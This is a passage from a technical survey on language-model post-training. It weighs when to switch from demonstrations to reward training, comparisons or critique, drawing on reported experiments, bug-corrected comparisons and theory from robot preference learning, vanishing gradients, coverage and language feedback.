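Here $J_{\text{SFT}}$ measures how well the model imitates, $J_{\text{RL}}$ measures how much reward it earns, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The bracketed term is the extra reward the model earns because it also imitates. Raising this extra reward steers $w$ towards the parts of imitation that help, though the method checks only their immediate effect on the reward.

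BRIDGE had the highest average score on five mathematics tests for each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and took less time than imitation followed by rewards. However, the training set contained only 8,500 problems. Imitation helps less with so little data, as Ding and colleagues found with their smallest set of demonstrations, so this setting favoured alternatives to the usual sequence.

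### Bugs that made the usual sequence look worse

Much of the apparent advantage of several merged methods comes from faulty comparisons. Limozin and colleagues found two bugs in popular training software that weakened ordinary SFT.

To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller groups and adds up their updates. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, discarded the updates from every group after the first when developers used a common memory-saving option. A second bug, in other software, gave each group equal weight even when one contained much more text than another. Fixing both raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. The merged methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug weakened only the models they were compared with.

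SRFT's problem was different. Its comparison model had learned too slowly because of the low learning rate described above.

The table compares Limozin and colleagues' corrected results with the scores that the merged methods' developers published. The Qwen figures are averages over six mathematics tests, and the Llama figures are averages over five.

| Training | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
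|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, corrected | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Imitation, then rewards, corrected | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| UPT | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 17.0% |

On Qwen, imitation alone roughly matched the merged methods, and the usual sequence beat them all. The sequence reached 55.6% even with only 50 steps of reward training instead of 500. SRFT still did better on three tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5% to the sequence's 59.9%.

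The gap was much larger on Llama, which was pretrained on less mathematics. Llama rarely solved a problem at first, so the reward part of a merged method had almost no correct answers to reinforce. After a separate imitation stage, it began reward training with about 60% of its answers correct.

These results overturn the published comparisons for SRFT and Prefix-RFT, but not necessarily for BRIDGE, which Limozin and colleagues did not test. Chen and colleagues, who proposed BRIDGE, trained their models with software that doesn't use DeepSpeed.

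### Long imitation or averaged updates?

Ding and colleagues also found that imitation followed by reward training beat merged training. On a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, reward training alone, Prefix-RFT, and LUFFY, which adds complete demonstrations to the model's own answers, all quickly reached about 71.5%. Imitation took longer to catch up.

LUFFY and reward training alone led early but soon levelled off. Ding and colleagues estimated their ceilings at 72.7% and 74.3%, respectively. Long imitation reached 76.9%, and adding reward training raised that to 78.1%.

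Some merged methods were also unstable. SRFT's scores fluctuated 2.6 times as much as those of ordinary reward training. UPT did worse than GRPO on the general Qwen model, but on the version specialized in mathematics it did better than reward training and the other merged methods. Even when training started from a finished SFT checkpoint, ordinary reward training did better than the merged methods.

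The merged methods trained on about 37,000 problems with solutions, while the long imitation run used 889,000. Ding and colleagues defend the difference by noting that most merged runs levelled off or became unstable within one pass, and that training them on the full dataset had worked poorly in early tests. The amount of data can't explain everything, because a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 24.2% after imitating only 1,000 solutions and 12.2% after training with UPT. But the 78.1% result still reflects the benefit of far more demonstrations as well as separate stages.

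Bansal and colleagues seem to contradict Ding and colleagues' result. At each step, they calculated two updates from the same parameters, one using demonstrations and the other using checkable rewards, and applied the average. This gave a higher pass@32 than imitation alone, reward training alone or the usual sequence at every pretraining checkpoint they tested.

| | Ding and colleagues | Bansal and colleagues |
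|---|---|---|
| Model | Mainly a fully pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters | Pretraining checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters |
| Demonstrations | 37,000 for merged training, up to 889,000 for separate imitation | One per problem for every method in the comparison |
| Merged training | LUFFY, SRFT, UPT and Prefix-RFT | Equal average of separate updates |
| Measure | Mostly pass@1 | Pass@32 |
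| Best result | Long imitation, then rewards | Averaged updates |

The two findings largely agree when compared on the same measure. Bansal and colleagues' averaged updates gave a lower pass@1 than either imitation or reward training alone, so their method would also have lost on Ding and colleagues' measure. Its higher pass@32 shows that the model could solve more problems given many attempts, even though each attempt was less reliable.

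A user who gets a single answer needs a high pass@1, but a high pass@32 is more useful when a program can check many answers and keep a correct one, or when more reward training will follow. A natural next experiment would train with averaged updates first and then with rewards alone, to see whether the second stage can turn the model's wider range of solutions into a higher pass@1.

Averaging also left the model's abilities outside mathematics almost unchanged, whereas a separate imitation stage weakens them. It may have avoided the problem with simply adding the imitation and reward losses, because Bansal and colleagues gave each signal its own optimizer, the part of the software that sets the size of each parameter change. Separate optimizers can stop large imitation updates from distorting the smaller reward updates.

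### When demonstrations and comparisons conflict

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, studied training on comparisons instead of checkable rewards. They argue that a model gradually loses what it learned in the first stage during the second, and prove that this can prevent it from ever reaching the best compromise between the two stages.

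To define that compromise, let $f_{\text{DPO}}$ be the loss on comparisons and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ the loss on demonstrations. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the importance of comparisons. The model's distance from the best compromise is

$$G_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\big[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big].$$

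The proof uses a simplified language model. Each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi_{y,x}$ of limited size, and the model gives it a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi_{y,x})$. Training this model amounts to training only the last layer of a real one. Training consists of $T$ steps of DPO followed by $T$ steps of SFT.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of $G_\lambda$ stays above a positive constant for some datasets, however large $T$ becomes. If training instead picks one of the two losses at random at each step, choosing DPO with probability $\lambda$, the expected gap shrinks towards zero at least as fast as a multiple of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ for any data in the simplified model.

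The example behind the first result has a single parameter, which one comparison pushes down and one demonstration pushes up. With the two losses weighted equally, the combined loss is lowest at −5. A long DPO stage takes the parameter below −10, where the comparison has little further effect. An equally long SFT stage then pushes it back above zero, and the combined loss ends at least 0.25 above its minimum.

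The theorem therefore shows that training in sequence *can* fail, not that it usually does. In the example, the two datasets conflict over the model's only parameter, whereas a large model may have enough parameters to fit both. DPO also comes first in the example, the reverse of the usual order. Finally, the theorem counts fitting the demonstrations as a goal in itself. A developer who uses them only to prepare the model for comparisons may not mind if it later forgets some of their wording.

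Fernando and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GPT-4's demonstrations and people's comparisons of chatbot answers. With training split equally between the two, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to those in the comparison dataset 65.6% of the time after sequential training. Randomly alternating between them raised this to 85.8%, and always training on whichever loss was further from its best value raised it to 86.1%. Scores on a broad knowledge test differed by no more than a point. Alternating took little extra computation, while calculating both losses at every step increased the running time by up to 58%.

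A gain of 20 points is large, but the sequential results were erratic. Raising the share of training spent on comparisons from a quarter to a half increased the win rate from 57.2% to 65.6%, but raising it to three-quarters lowered it to 59.4%. Alternation also won by more than 20 points at those two splits, so noise alone is unlikely to explain its lead. For chatbots trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, alternation needs few extra resources compared with a single switch and is worth testing against a carefully tuned sequence.

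## Does theory predict when to move from demonstrations to comparisons?

In the experiments so far, researchers found good switch points by trying several and comparing the results. A theory that predicted the switch point would save most of that work. Researchers working on robots that learn people's preferences have come close to one, because they study which kind of feedback is most informative at each moment. Reinforcement learning researchers instead study whether a model's own answers vary enough for it to learn anything from a reward.

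### Why demonstrations might come first

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved a theorem about the order of feedback for robots. They describe each movement $\xi$ by a short list of known features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. They assume the person's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, so the robot only has to learn the weights $\omega$.

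The robot begins with a belief, which is a probability for each possible set of weights. A demonstration $\xi_D$ updates this belief through the assumption that people are exponentially more likely to demonstrate better movements:

$$P(\xi_D\mid\omega) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\omega\cdot\Phi(\xi_D)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people demonstrate what they want. After the demonstrations, the robot asks the person to compare movements. It picks the question $Q$ whose answer $q$ has the highest expected information gain under its current belief $b$:

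$$I(\omega; q\mid Q,b) = H(q\mid Q,b) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q\mid\omega,Q)\big].$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is a poor question, because a person can hardly tell the two speeds apart.

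According to the theorem, a robot that receives the demonstrations first learns at least as much in total as one that asks its questions first. Write $D$ for the demonstrations, $q^*$ for the answers to questions picked after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ for the answers to questions picked without them. The proof is one line:

$$I(\omega; D, q^*) = I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; q^*\mid D) \;\ge\; I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; \tilde q\mid D) = I(\omega; \tilde q, D).$$

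The two equalities split the total into what the demonstrations reveal, which is the same in both orders, and what the answers add. The inequality holds because a robot that has seen the demonstrations can pick the questions that add most to them, while a robot that asks first has to guess what the demonstrations will leave uncertain.

The argument depends on the robot being able to choose its questions but not its demonstrations. It doesn't require demonstrations to be richer than comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues note that it applies whenever the robot can influence one kind of feedback but not another. By the same reasoning, a fixed collection of old comparisons should come before demonstrations the robot requests for particular situations.

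### An example with four styles and two details

Suppose a person wants an assistant to write emails at one of four levels of formality, and either with or without a greeting. All eight combinations are equally likely, so the assistant has three bits to learn. The person writes one email as a demonstration, which reveals the level of formality (two bits) but not the greeting preference, because the person was in a hurry and added or left out the greeting at random. The assistant then shows two emails at the right level, one with a greeting and one without, and the person's choice supplies the third bit.

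If the comparison comes first, the assistant could ask about the greeting or about formality. To ask about formality, it might show a very formal email and a very casual one to find out which half of the scale the person prefers. Either question yields one bit, so the assistant has no reason to favour one. If it asks about formality, the demonstration then repeats what it has just learned, the greeting remains unknown, and the assistant ends with two bits instead of three. If it happens to ask about the greeting, it ends with all three.

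An assistant that knew what the demonstration would reveal could avoid the waste by asking about the greeting. So putting demonstrations first may bring only a small benefit, even when the theorem holds.

### Does the theorem hold for a series of questions?

The proof is sound for a single question. For a series, it requires the robot to pick the best series, but Bıyık and colleagues' robot chooses greedily, picking the best next question each time. Bıyık (2022) restates the theorem in his thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, and describes the questions in the proof as greedily optimal. The most informative next question doesn't always begin the most informative series, so the inequality doesn't follow for a series chosen greedily.

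A small example shows how it can fail. A person has two independent preferences, each equally likely to be yes or no. The robot can ask two of three questions: whether the first preference is yes, whether the second is, or whether at least one is. Without a demonstration, asking about one preference gives 1 bit of information, and asking whether at least one is yes gives 0.81 bits on average. The robot therefore asks about each preference in turn and learns both.

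Suppose instead that a demonstration comes first and suggests that both preferences are no, with 70% reliability for each. The chance that at least one is a yes is then 51%. Asking whether at least one is a yes is now worth almost 1 bit, compared with 0.88 for asking about either preference alone, so the greedy robot asks that question. If the answer is yes, three combinations remain, and one more yes-or-no question can't always separate them. If the demonstration suggests anything else, the robot still learns both preferences. The robot that saw the demonstration first therefore learns less on average.

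The theorem would hold if the robot planned its whole series in advance, because any plan that works without demonstrations is also available with them. But finding the best plan is generally intractable, so the robot chooses greedily. Both the paper and the thesis acknowledge that greedy choice has no performance guarantee for information gain.

In simulations, the order made little difference. Bıyık and colleagues had simulated people provide one ideal demonstration and answer 15 comparisons in each of four tasks, including driving and moving a robot arm. Over 100 runs per task, the robot's estimate of the weights was consistently but only slightly better when the demonstration came first. They used a single demonstration because the gap became very small with more. Leaving out the demonstration worsened the estimate far more than changing the order did, especially when the robot had asked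 only a few questions.

In another of their experiments, one demonstration and 10 comparisons taught the robot about as much as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in moving the arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the arm, because good demonstrations of that task are hard to produce and poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights. The theorem does not give a number of demonstrations at which to stop, and Bıyık and colleagues leave that question for future work.

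### When to stop asking

They do offer a rule for ending the comparisons. If $c(Q)$ is the cost of a question to the person, measured in bits, the robot should stop when

$$\max_Q\big[I(\omega;q\mid Q,b) - c(Q)\big] < 0.$$

If the demonstration in the email example had made the assistant 95% sure about the greeting, a comparison would provide only 0.29 bits of information on average. The assistant should then ask only if that gain outweighs the burden of asking.

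The proof relies on overlap between answers. Several answers together can't be worth more than the sum of what each would be worth alone, so if even the best question isn't worth asking, no list of questions is either. The argument holds for a list fixed in advance, but the robot adapts its questions to earlier answers, so the rule can make it stop asking too soon.

With three equally likely possibilities, questions of the form "Is it this one?", and a penalty of 0.93 bits per question, the rule ends the process immediately because the first question is worth only 0.92 bits. But two times in three the answer would be no, leaving two equally likely possibilities and a second question worth a full bit. Asking the first question, and the second when needed, gains on average about 0.03 bits more than the penalties. An appendix to the thesis makes a related point about another method, whose guarantees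 for greedy choice fail once the robot has seen some answers.

### Letting the learner choose the kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm choose the order of demonstrations and comparisons. They simulated a robot crossing 25-by-25 grids of coloured squares, where the person's reward depended on three colour values. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm requested whichever available demonstration or comparison it calculated would leave the fewest rewards still possible.

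On average across 50 different true rewards, demonstrations were more useful early on, when the algorithm had little information, and comparisons were more useful later, for settling the details. Using both gave more accurate results than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. This supports the usual order more directly than the theorem does, because the algorithm could request comparisons from the start.

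The set-up favoured demonstrations in three ways. The simulated person never made a mistake, so a demonstration ruled out every reward function that would have made another route better. The algorithm judged a comparison by the less helpful of its two possible answers, but a demonstration by its average result. Each request also counted as one round, however long a person would have taken to answer it.

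Jeon and colleagues point out that a developer can account for the effort each type of feedback takes, and doing so could move the switch considerably. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took about three times as long to write a summary as to choose between two. At those speeds, a demonstration is the better request only while it is more than about three times as informative as the best available comparison. When to switch then depends on what the learner already knows and how long each type of feedback takes, and a developer would have to recalculate it as training goes on.

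### Why the argument transfers poorly to language models

A learner that updates a belief doesn't forget earlier feedback, because it multiplies the belief by one factor for each piece of feedback and the product is the same in any order. If the sets of demonstrations and comparisons were fixed, their order would make no difference. But order does matter for language models, where Fu and colleagues' model lost 12 points when imitation followed reward training. That loss came from the way training changes a network, which the robot theory leaves out.

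The theory also assumes that a robot can do what a person wants once it knows what that is. In mathematics, everyone already knows that the answer should be correct, but a base model still needs demonstrations because it can't reliably produce correct answers. A theory of what people want can't measure that need.

Nobody has a short list of features that determines whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, and maintaining an exact probability distribution over the billions of parameters in a large reward model is infeasible. Even for robots, Bıyık and colleagues list modeling reward as a weighted sum of features as a limitation.

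A more serious problem is the assumption that people's mistakes are random, so that the right answer is always the one they are most likely to choose. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people approved 65% of the wrong answers they saw from a model whose reward was trained on judgments of arguments. When errors are biased like this, more comparisons make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

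Part of the original argument still holds. Llama 2's annotators compared answers from the latest models, so the choices they saw depended on the training up to that point. Training on demonstrations first can make such comparisons more useful by removing gross faults, so that people can judge finer differences. This is a reason to use some demonstrations before the first comparisons, but it doesn't establish how many are needed.

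### When rewards have nothing to work with

Reinforcement learning has a more basic requirement, which is that some of the model's answers earn more reward than others. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the average reward of a model's answers to a prompt $x$. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta V$, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that average fastest, and the gradient's length shows how strong the training signal is. They proved that

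$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6L\,\gamma\,\big(\text{STD}[r]\big)^{2/3}.$$

$L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the model's predictions, and $\text{STD}[r]$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. If all the answers get nearly the same reward, the training signal nearly disappears, even if they are all bad. The result applies to both checkable rewards and learned reward models.

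A pass-or-fail reward makes the difference from imitation easy to see. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\nabla_\theta V = p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ is correct}\big].$$

The average on the right is the signal the model would get from imitating those same correct answers. Reward training multiplies this signal by the success rate $p$, so when $p$ is 0.1%, imitation gives a signal a thousand times stronger.

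In practice, training estimates the gradient from a limited number of answers. The table shows the effect for a model that writes 16 answers to a problem, and for a person who compares two of them.

| Success rate | At least one of 16 answers is correct | One of two answers is correct and the other wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 56% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 97% | 32% |

The last column is $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance of the reward, so rewards and comparisons both depend on $p(1-p)$ here. At a success rate of 0.1%, a person asked which of two answers is correct would nearly always see two wrong ones. Two wrong answers can still differ in clarity or tone, so comparisons of general quality may be informative long before comparisons of correctness are.

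The table has no sharp threshold. For an even chance of at least one success, a model needs about 700 answers at a success rate of 0.1%, 14 at 5% and 4 at 20%, so a developer with more computation can start reward training earlier. The model also learns little from problems it has nearly mastered, because two answers differ no more often at a success rate of 95% than at 5%.

Razin and colleagues looked for vanishing gradients in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by current standards. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied, and reward training had little effect on them. Controlled experiments showed that learning could be extremely slow even when poor exploration wasn't the cause. Raising the learning rate, making the model's sampling more random and rewarding it for varied output did not adequately fix the problem.

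A short stage of imitation worked better. On some datasets, reward training that followed imitation of demonstrations for 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them. If imitation is needed only to make rewards vary, a small amount can be enough, as it was for Raghavendra and colleagues' much larger model.

The theorem doesn't apply to DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The training signal there comes from answers already in the dataset, so it remains even if the model would never write those answers. DPO can still fail from a poor starting point, as it did for Raghavendra and colleagues, but this theorem can't predict when.

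### A formal definition of coverage

A model's success rate on one problem is a simple case of coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it more generally by comparing the model $\hat\pi$ with a distribution $\pi$ that contains good answers, such as the text the model learned from:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

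This is the share of $\pi$'s answers that the model gives at least $N$ times less often than $\pi$ does, so lower is better. If $\pi$ gives an answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.02% of the time, the ratio is 500, so the answer counts as missing at $N = 100$ but not at $N = 1{,}000$.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed. With a number of samples proportional to $N$, the reward is lower than $\pi$'s by roughly $\text{Cov}_N$. For reinforcement learning, they note only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. A developer who treats coverage as the condition for starting reward training is therefore relying on a plausible extension of the theorem.

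Their main result helps explain why imitation is good preparation. They show that learning to predict text can give a model good coverage even when its loss remains high. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare type, and the training data include none of these. A model that gives such answers zero probability has an infinite KL divergence from the true distribution but is missing only 0.1% of the answers. A few extreme cases can dominate KL divergence because it is an average, while coverage depends on how many such cases there are.

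The same difference makes the loss an unreliable guide to the switch. Chen and colleagues derive a bound that connects the two,

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) \le \frac{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)},$$

but KL divergence over a whole answer generally grows with its length. With a divergence of 10 and $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is 1.7, which says nothing about a quantity that can't exceed 1. In a test on finding paths through graphs, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage got worse. A developer who waited for the lowest loss would have passed the best checkpoint for best-of-$N$ sampling.

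Coverage of the training text helps only if the text contains good answers. If a tenth of the answers in the data are correct and the model misses 1% of the data at level $N/10$, the shortfall at $N$ samples can be ten times as large, or 10%. Weak demonstrations therefore limit the next stage even when the model has learned them well.

The definition is also hard to apply because it requires the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to answers, and nobody knows these for text written by people. They are available when another model wrote the demonstrations and the developer can read its probabilities. Otherwise, the developer has to use a stand-in such as pass@k, which researchers have measured during SFT.

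### Can a model combine the skills it has?

Low coverage can mean either that a model lacks a skill the solution requires or that it has every skill but fails to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring these two problems separately before reward training begins.

To find out how often a model produces complete solutions, a developer calculates pass@k with as many samples as the budget allows. To test the skills, the developer breaks a known solution into steps, gives the model what it needs for each step and records how often it gets that step right. The lowest of these success rates is the skill score. The two results place a model and task in one of three regimes.

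| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate skills | Suggested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach of sampling | Reliable | Ordinary reward training |
| Composition-limited | Very rare | Reliable | Rewards if any solutions turn up; otherwise examples that combine the skills, easier problems first or rewards for partial progress |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare | At least one is weak or missing | Demonstrations or further pretraining that teach the skill |

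A model could also solve whole problems while failing the tests of separate skills. Qu treats this as a sign that the measurement is flawed, because the model may have memorized the answers or solved the problems in a different way.

Another test is to give the model the opening steps of a correct solution and measure how often it can finish. If a few steps greatly increase that rate, the difficulty is probably in finding and joining the steps.

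Qu tried these ideas on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G.

Some versions of each model learned only F from demonstrations, while others learned F and G separately. Some were then trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. Every version received the same 150 GRPO updates, with a reward only when every step was correct. The table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after GRPO.

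| Demonstrations | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

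The models that had learned F and G separately carried out each operation almost perfectly. If combining the operations required nothing more, even 99% accuracy per step would solve 96% of the four-step problems. But none of the three models produced a correct solution in 9,600 attempts, because they couldn't move from one operation to the next. The two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO, since it had no correct solutions to reinforce, but adding a hundred examples that combined F and G was enough for them to learn.

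Gemma was the exception, and Qu traced its progress to the training problems. Before reward training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. These few successes were apparently enough for GRPO to build on, although Gemma had solved none of the new problems in the test. A score of zero on a test set therefore doesn't prove that reward training will fail, and sampling answers to the training problems is a better check.

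The models that learned F and then saw 300 combined examples don't fit the scheme well. They almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, so by Qu's measure they would fall in the acquisition-limited regime. Yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, and reward training improved them considerably. Qu concedes that the skill measure hasn't yet been shown to predict anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. The measure may still help a developer choose what to include in the next demonstrations.

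Natural problems will be harder to classify, because most have several valid solutions and no agreed list of skills. Qu also has no principled way to set the boundaries between regimes, but suggests basing them on the number of answers sampled during reward training.

### Why these theories don't give a date

The work on gradients and coverage describes the earliest point at which reward training can start, but reaching that point is not a reason to stop imitating. At a success rate of 20%, nearly every group of 16 answers contains a success. Yet in Ding and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model that already averaged 69% after a short imitation stage still gained a little from a longer stage.

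Predicting the best moment to switch would require knowing how much another thousand demonstrations would improve the final model, and how much the same effort put into comparisons or rewards would improve it. The robot theory allows this calculation, in bits, for a learner with a handful of unknown weights. For language models, the nearest equivalent is the set of curves Ding and colleagues fitted to their training runs, but a developer can draw such curves only after starting reward training from several checkpoints.

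## Does theory predict when to move to critique?

A critique usually contains more information than a score, but it is hard to say how much more. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers still don't know when written feedback lets a model learn from fewer examples. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete theory so far.

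### Learning without seeing the reward

In their setting, a learner repeatedly tries an action $a$, such as an answer to a problem, and reads text $o$ about it. Each action also earns a reward that the learner never sees, so the learner has to work out from the text which action would earn the most.

To do this, it considers hypotheses $\eta$, each of which describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward $r_\eta(a)$ of every action and the feedback each action would receive. For a learner that recommends films, one hypothesis might be that the user likes recent fantasy. After each piece of feedback, a consistency check gives every hypothesis a penalty $\ell(a,o,\eta)$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the feedback doesn't contradict the hypothesis, although the hypothesis may still be false.

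Xu and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by how long the learner can be left in doubt. Suppose it has tried actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. A new action is still in doubt if two hypotheses $\eta$ and $\eta'$ disagree about its reward by more than $\epsilon$, although the earlier feedback hardly separates them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim f_{\eta'}(a_i)}\big[\ell(a_i,o,\eta)\big]-\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)\Big)\le\epsilon^2.$$

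Here $f_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the feedback that $a_i$ would receive if $\eta'$ were true, and $\ell^{\min}_{\eta'}(a_i)$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis could get from that feedback. The "transfer eluder dimension" $d$ is essentially the length of the longest sequence in which every action is still in doubt when the learner reaches it. If $d$ is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to determine the rewards of all other actions.

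The paper also presents an algorithm that keeps only the hypotheses consistent with the feedback so far. Over $T$ attempts, the total reward it misses grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}\sqrt{d}$, so the average reward missed per attempt shrinks towards zero.

### A hidden solution with five steps

Their main example is a solution with $L$ steps, where each step has $S$ options and only one option is right. The table shows how the difficulty grows under each of four kinds of feedback.

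| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | Order for $S=10$, $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $S^L$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first error is | $SL$ | 50 |
| Where the first error is, and its correction | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

With a right-or-wrong reward, each failure rules out only one of 100,000 combinations. If a critic locates the first error, each failure rules out an option for that step, so the learner can settle one step at a time and fails at most 45 times. If the critic also corrects the error, each failure gives the learner a correct step, so it fails at most five times. A demonstration gives the learner the whole answer before it has failed at all.

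A pretrained model, however, starts out better than blind guessing. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 33% of attempts, and a right-or-wrong reward works well. If it gets each step right 20% of the time, it succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and feedback that locates the error helps a great deal.

The framework covers comparisons, but the example leaves them out. Their value depends heavily on what the judge notices. If the judge can only recognize a complete solution, almost any two attempts will tie, so comparisons would at best halve the search. If the judge notices which attempt stays correct for longer, and can report a tie, the learner can test two options at once and would need at most 25 comparisons.

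### Why this ranking isn't a training order

The example ranks demonstrations first, critique second and right-or-wrong verdicts last, whereas the usual training order puts critique last. Developers who followed the ranking literally would keep using demonstrations, or go straight to critique if nobody could supply demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if feedback distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as the hypotheses' rewards do, it is never harder to learn from than the reward, by their measure of difficulty. This result gives no reason to delay critique until after comparisons.

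The theory leaves out the reasons for the usual order. It counts every piece of feedback equally, although people take longer to write a critique than to make a comparison. It assumes that somebody can provide the feedback, even when the problem is too hard for anyone available to demonstrate a solution. Its learner searches for the answer to one problem without changing any model parameters, so the theory doesn't show what the learner could apply to the next problem. In the example, no other feedback can beat a demonstration, partly because the learner has nothing to learn beyond that one answer.

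The amount of feedback can also change which type is most informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) found that demonstrations gave a simulated learner more information about the reward when it received only a few pieces of feedback. With unlimited data, comparisons gave it more, because they could rank all possible behaviours against one another.

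Song and colleagues, who developed feedback modelling, did analyse changes to a model's parameters, using a simplified model that learns from a fixed batch of its early answers. When few answers succeed, the model learns little from rewards, and even the successes may change its internal representation in only a few directions. Predicting critiques provides a signal in other directions. This suggests introducing critique earlier than usual, while the success rate is low, but the analysis doesn't specify a rate at which to switch.

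A developer also can't calculate a switch point from the transfer eluder dimension, which Xu and colleagues say can't be estimated directly for language models. A high value doesn't necessarily mean that learning will be slow. If feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one attempt.

### What happens when the critic is biased

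The guarantees require that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the true hypothesis is among those it considers, and that the feedback is unbiased. "Unbiased" here means that the true hypothesis gets the lowest average penalty for every action. Individual critiques can be wrong, as long as their errors don't consistently favour a false hypothesis.

In the five-step problem, suppose the right option for step two is an unusual method. A critic that wrongly objects to it one time in ten causes only a delay, because the learner can submit it again. A critic that always objects to it makes the learner discard it and never find the solution, which a slow search with a reliable answer key would eventually have found.

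Xu and colleagues extend their bound to cover such errors. If the true hypothesis's average penalty can exceed the minimum by $\Delta$, the bound includes an added loss per attempt proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta}$, which further attempts don't remove. Even a small bias can therefore add substantially to the bound, since $\sqrt{0.01}$ is 0.1.

To test the assumption, the team read through ten games of Battleship played by a language model. The true hypothesis remained among the model's candidates in about 96% of steps. But the game's reports of hits and misses were accurate, so the test shows that the model could interpret reliable feedback, not that an AI critic would be unbiased.

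### How much is a better verdict worth?

A critic can also help the judge, while the model continues to learn from comparisons. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and a judge picks correctly with probability $q$, the verdict carries

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information. That is about 0.03 bits at 60% accuracy, 0.19 at 75%, 0.53 at 90% and 0.71 at 95%. A critique that raises accuracy from 60% to 75% therefore makes each verdict worth about 6.5 times as much. If errors are independent, the majority of 15 verdicts at 75% accuracy is right about as often as the majority of 101 verdicts at 60%, roughly 98% of the time.

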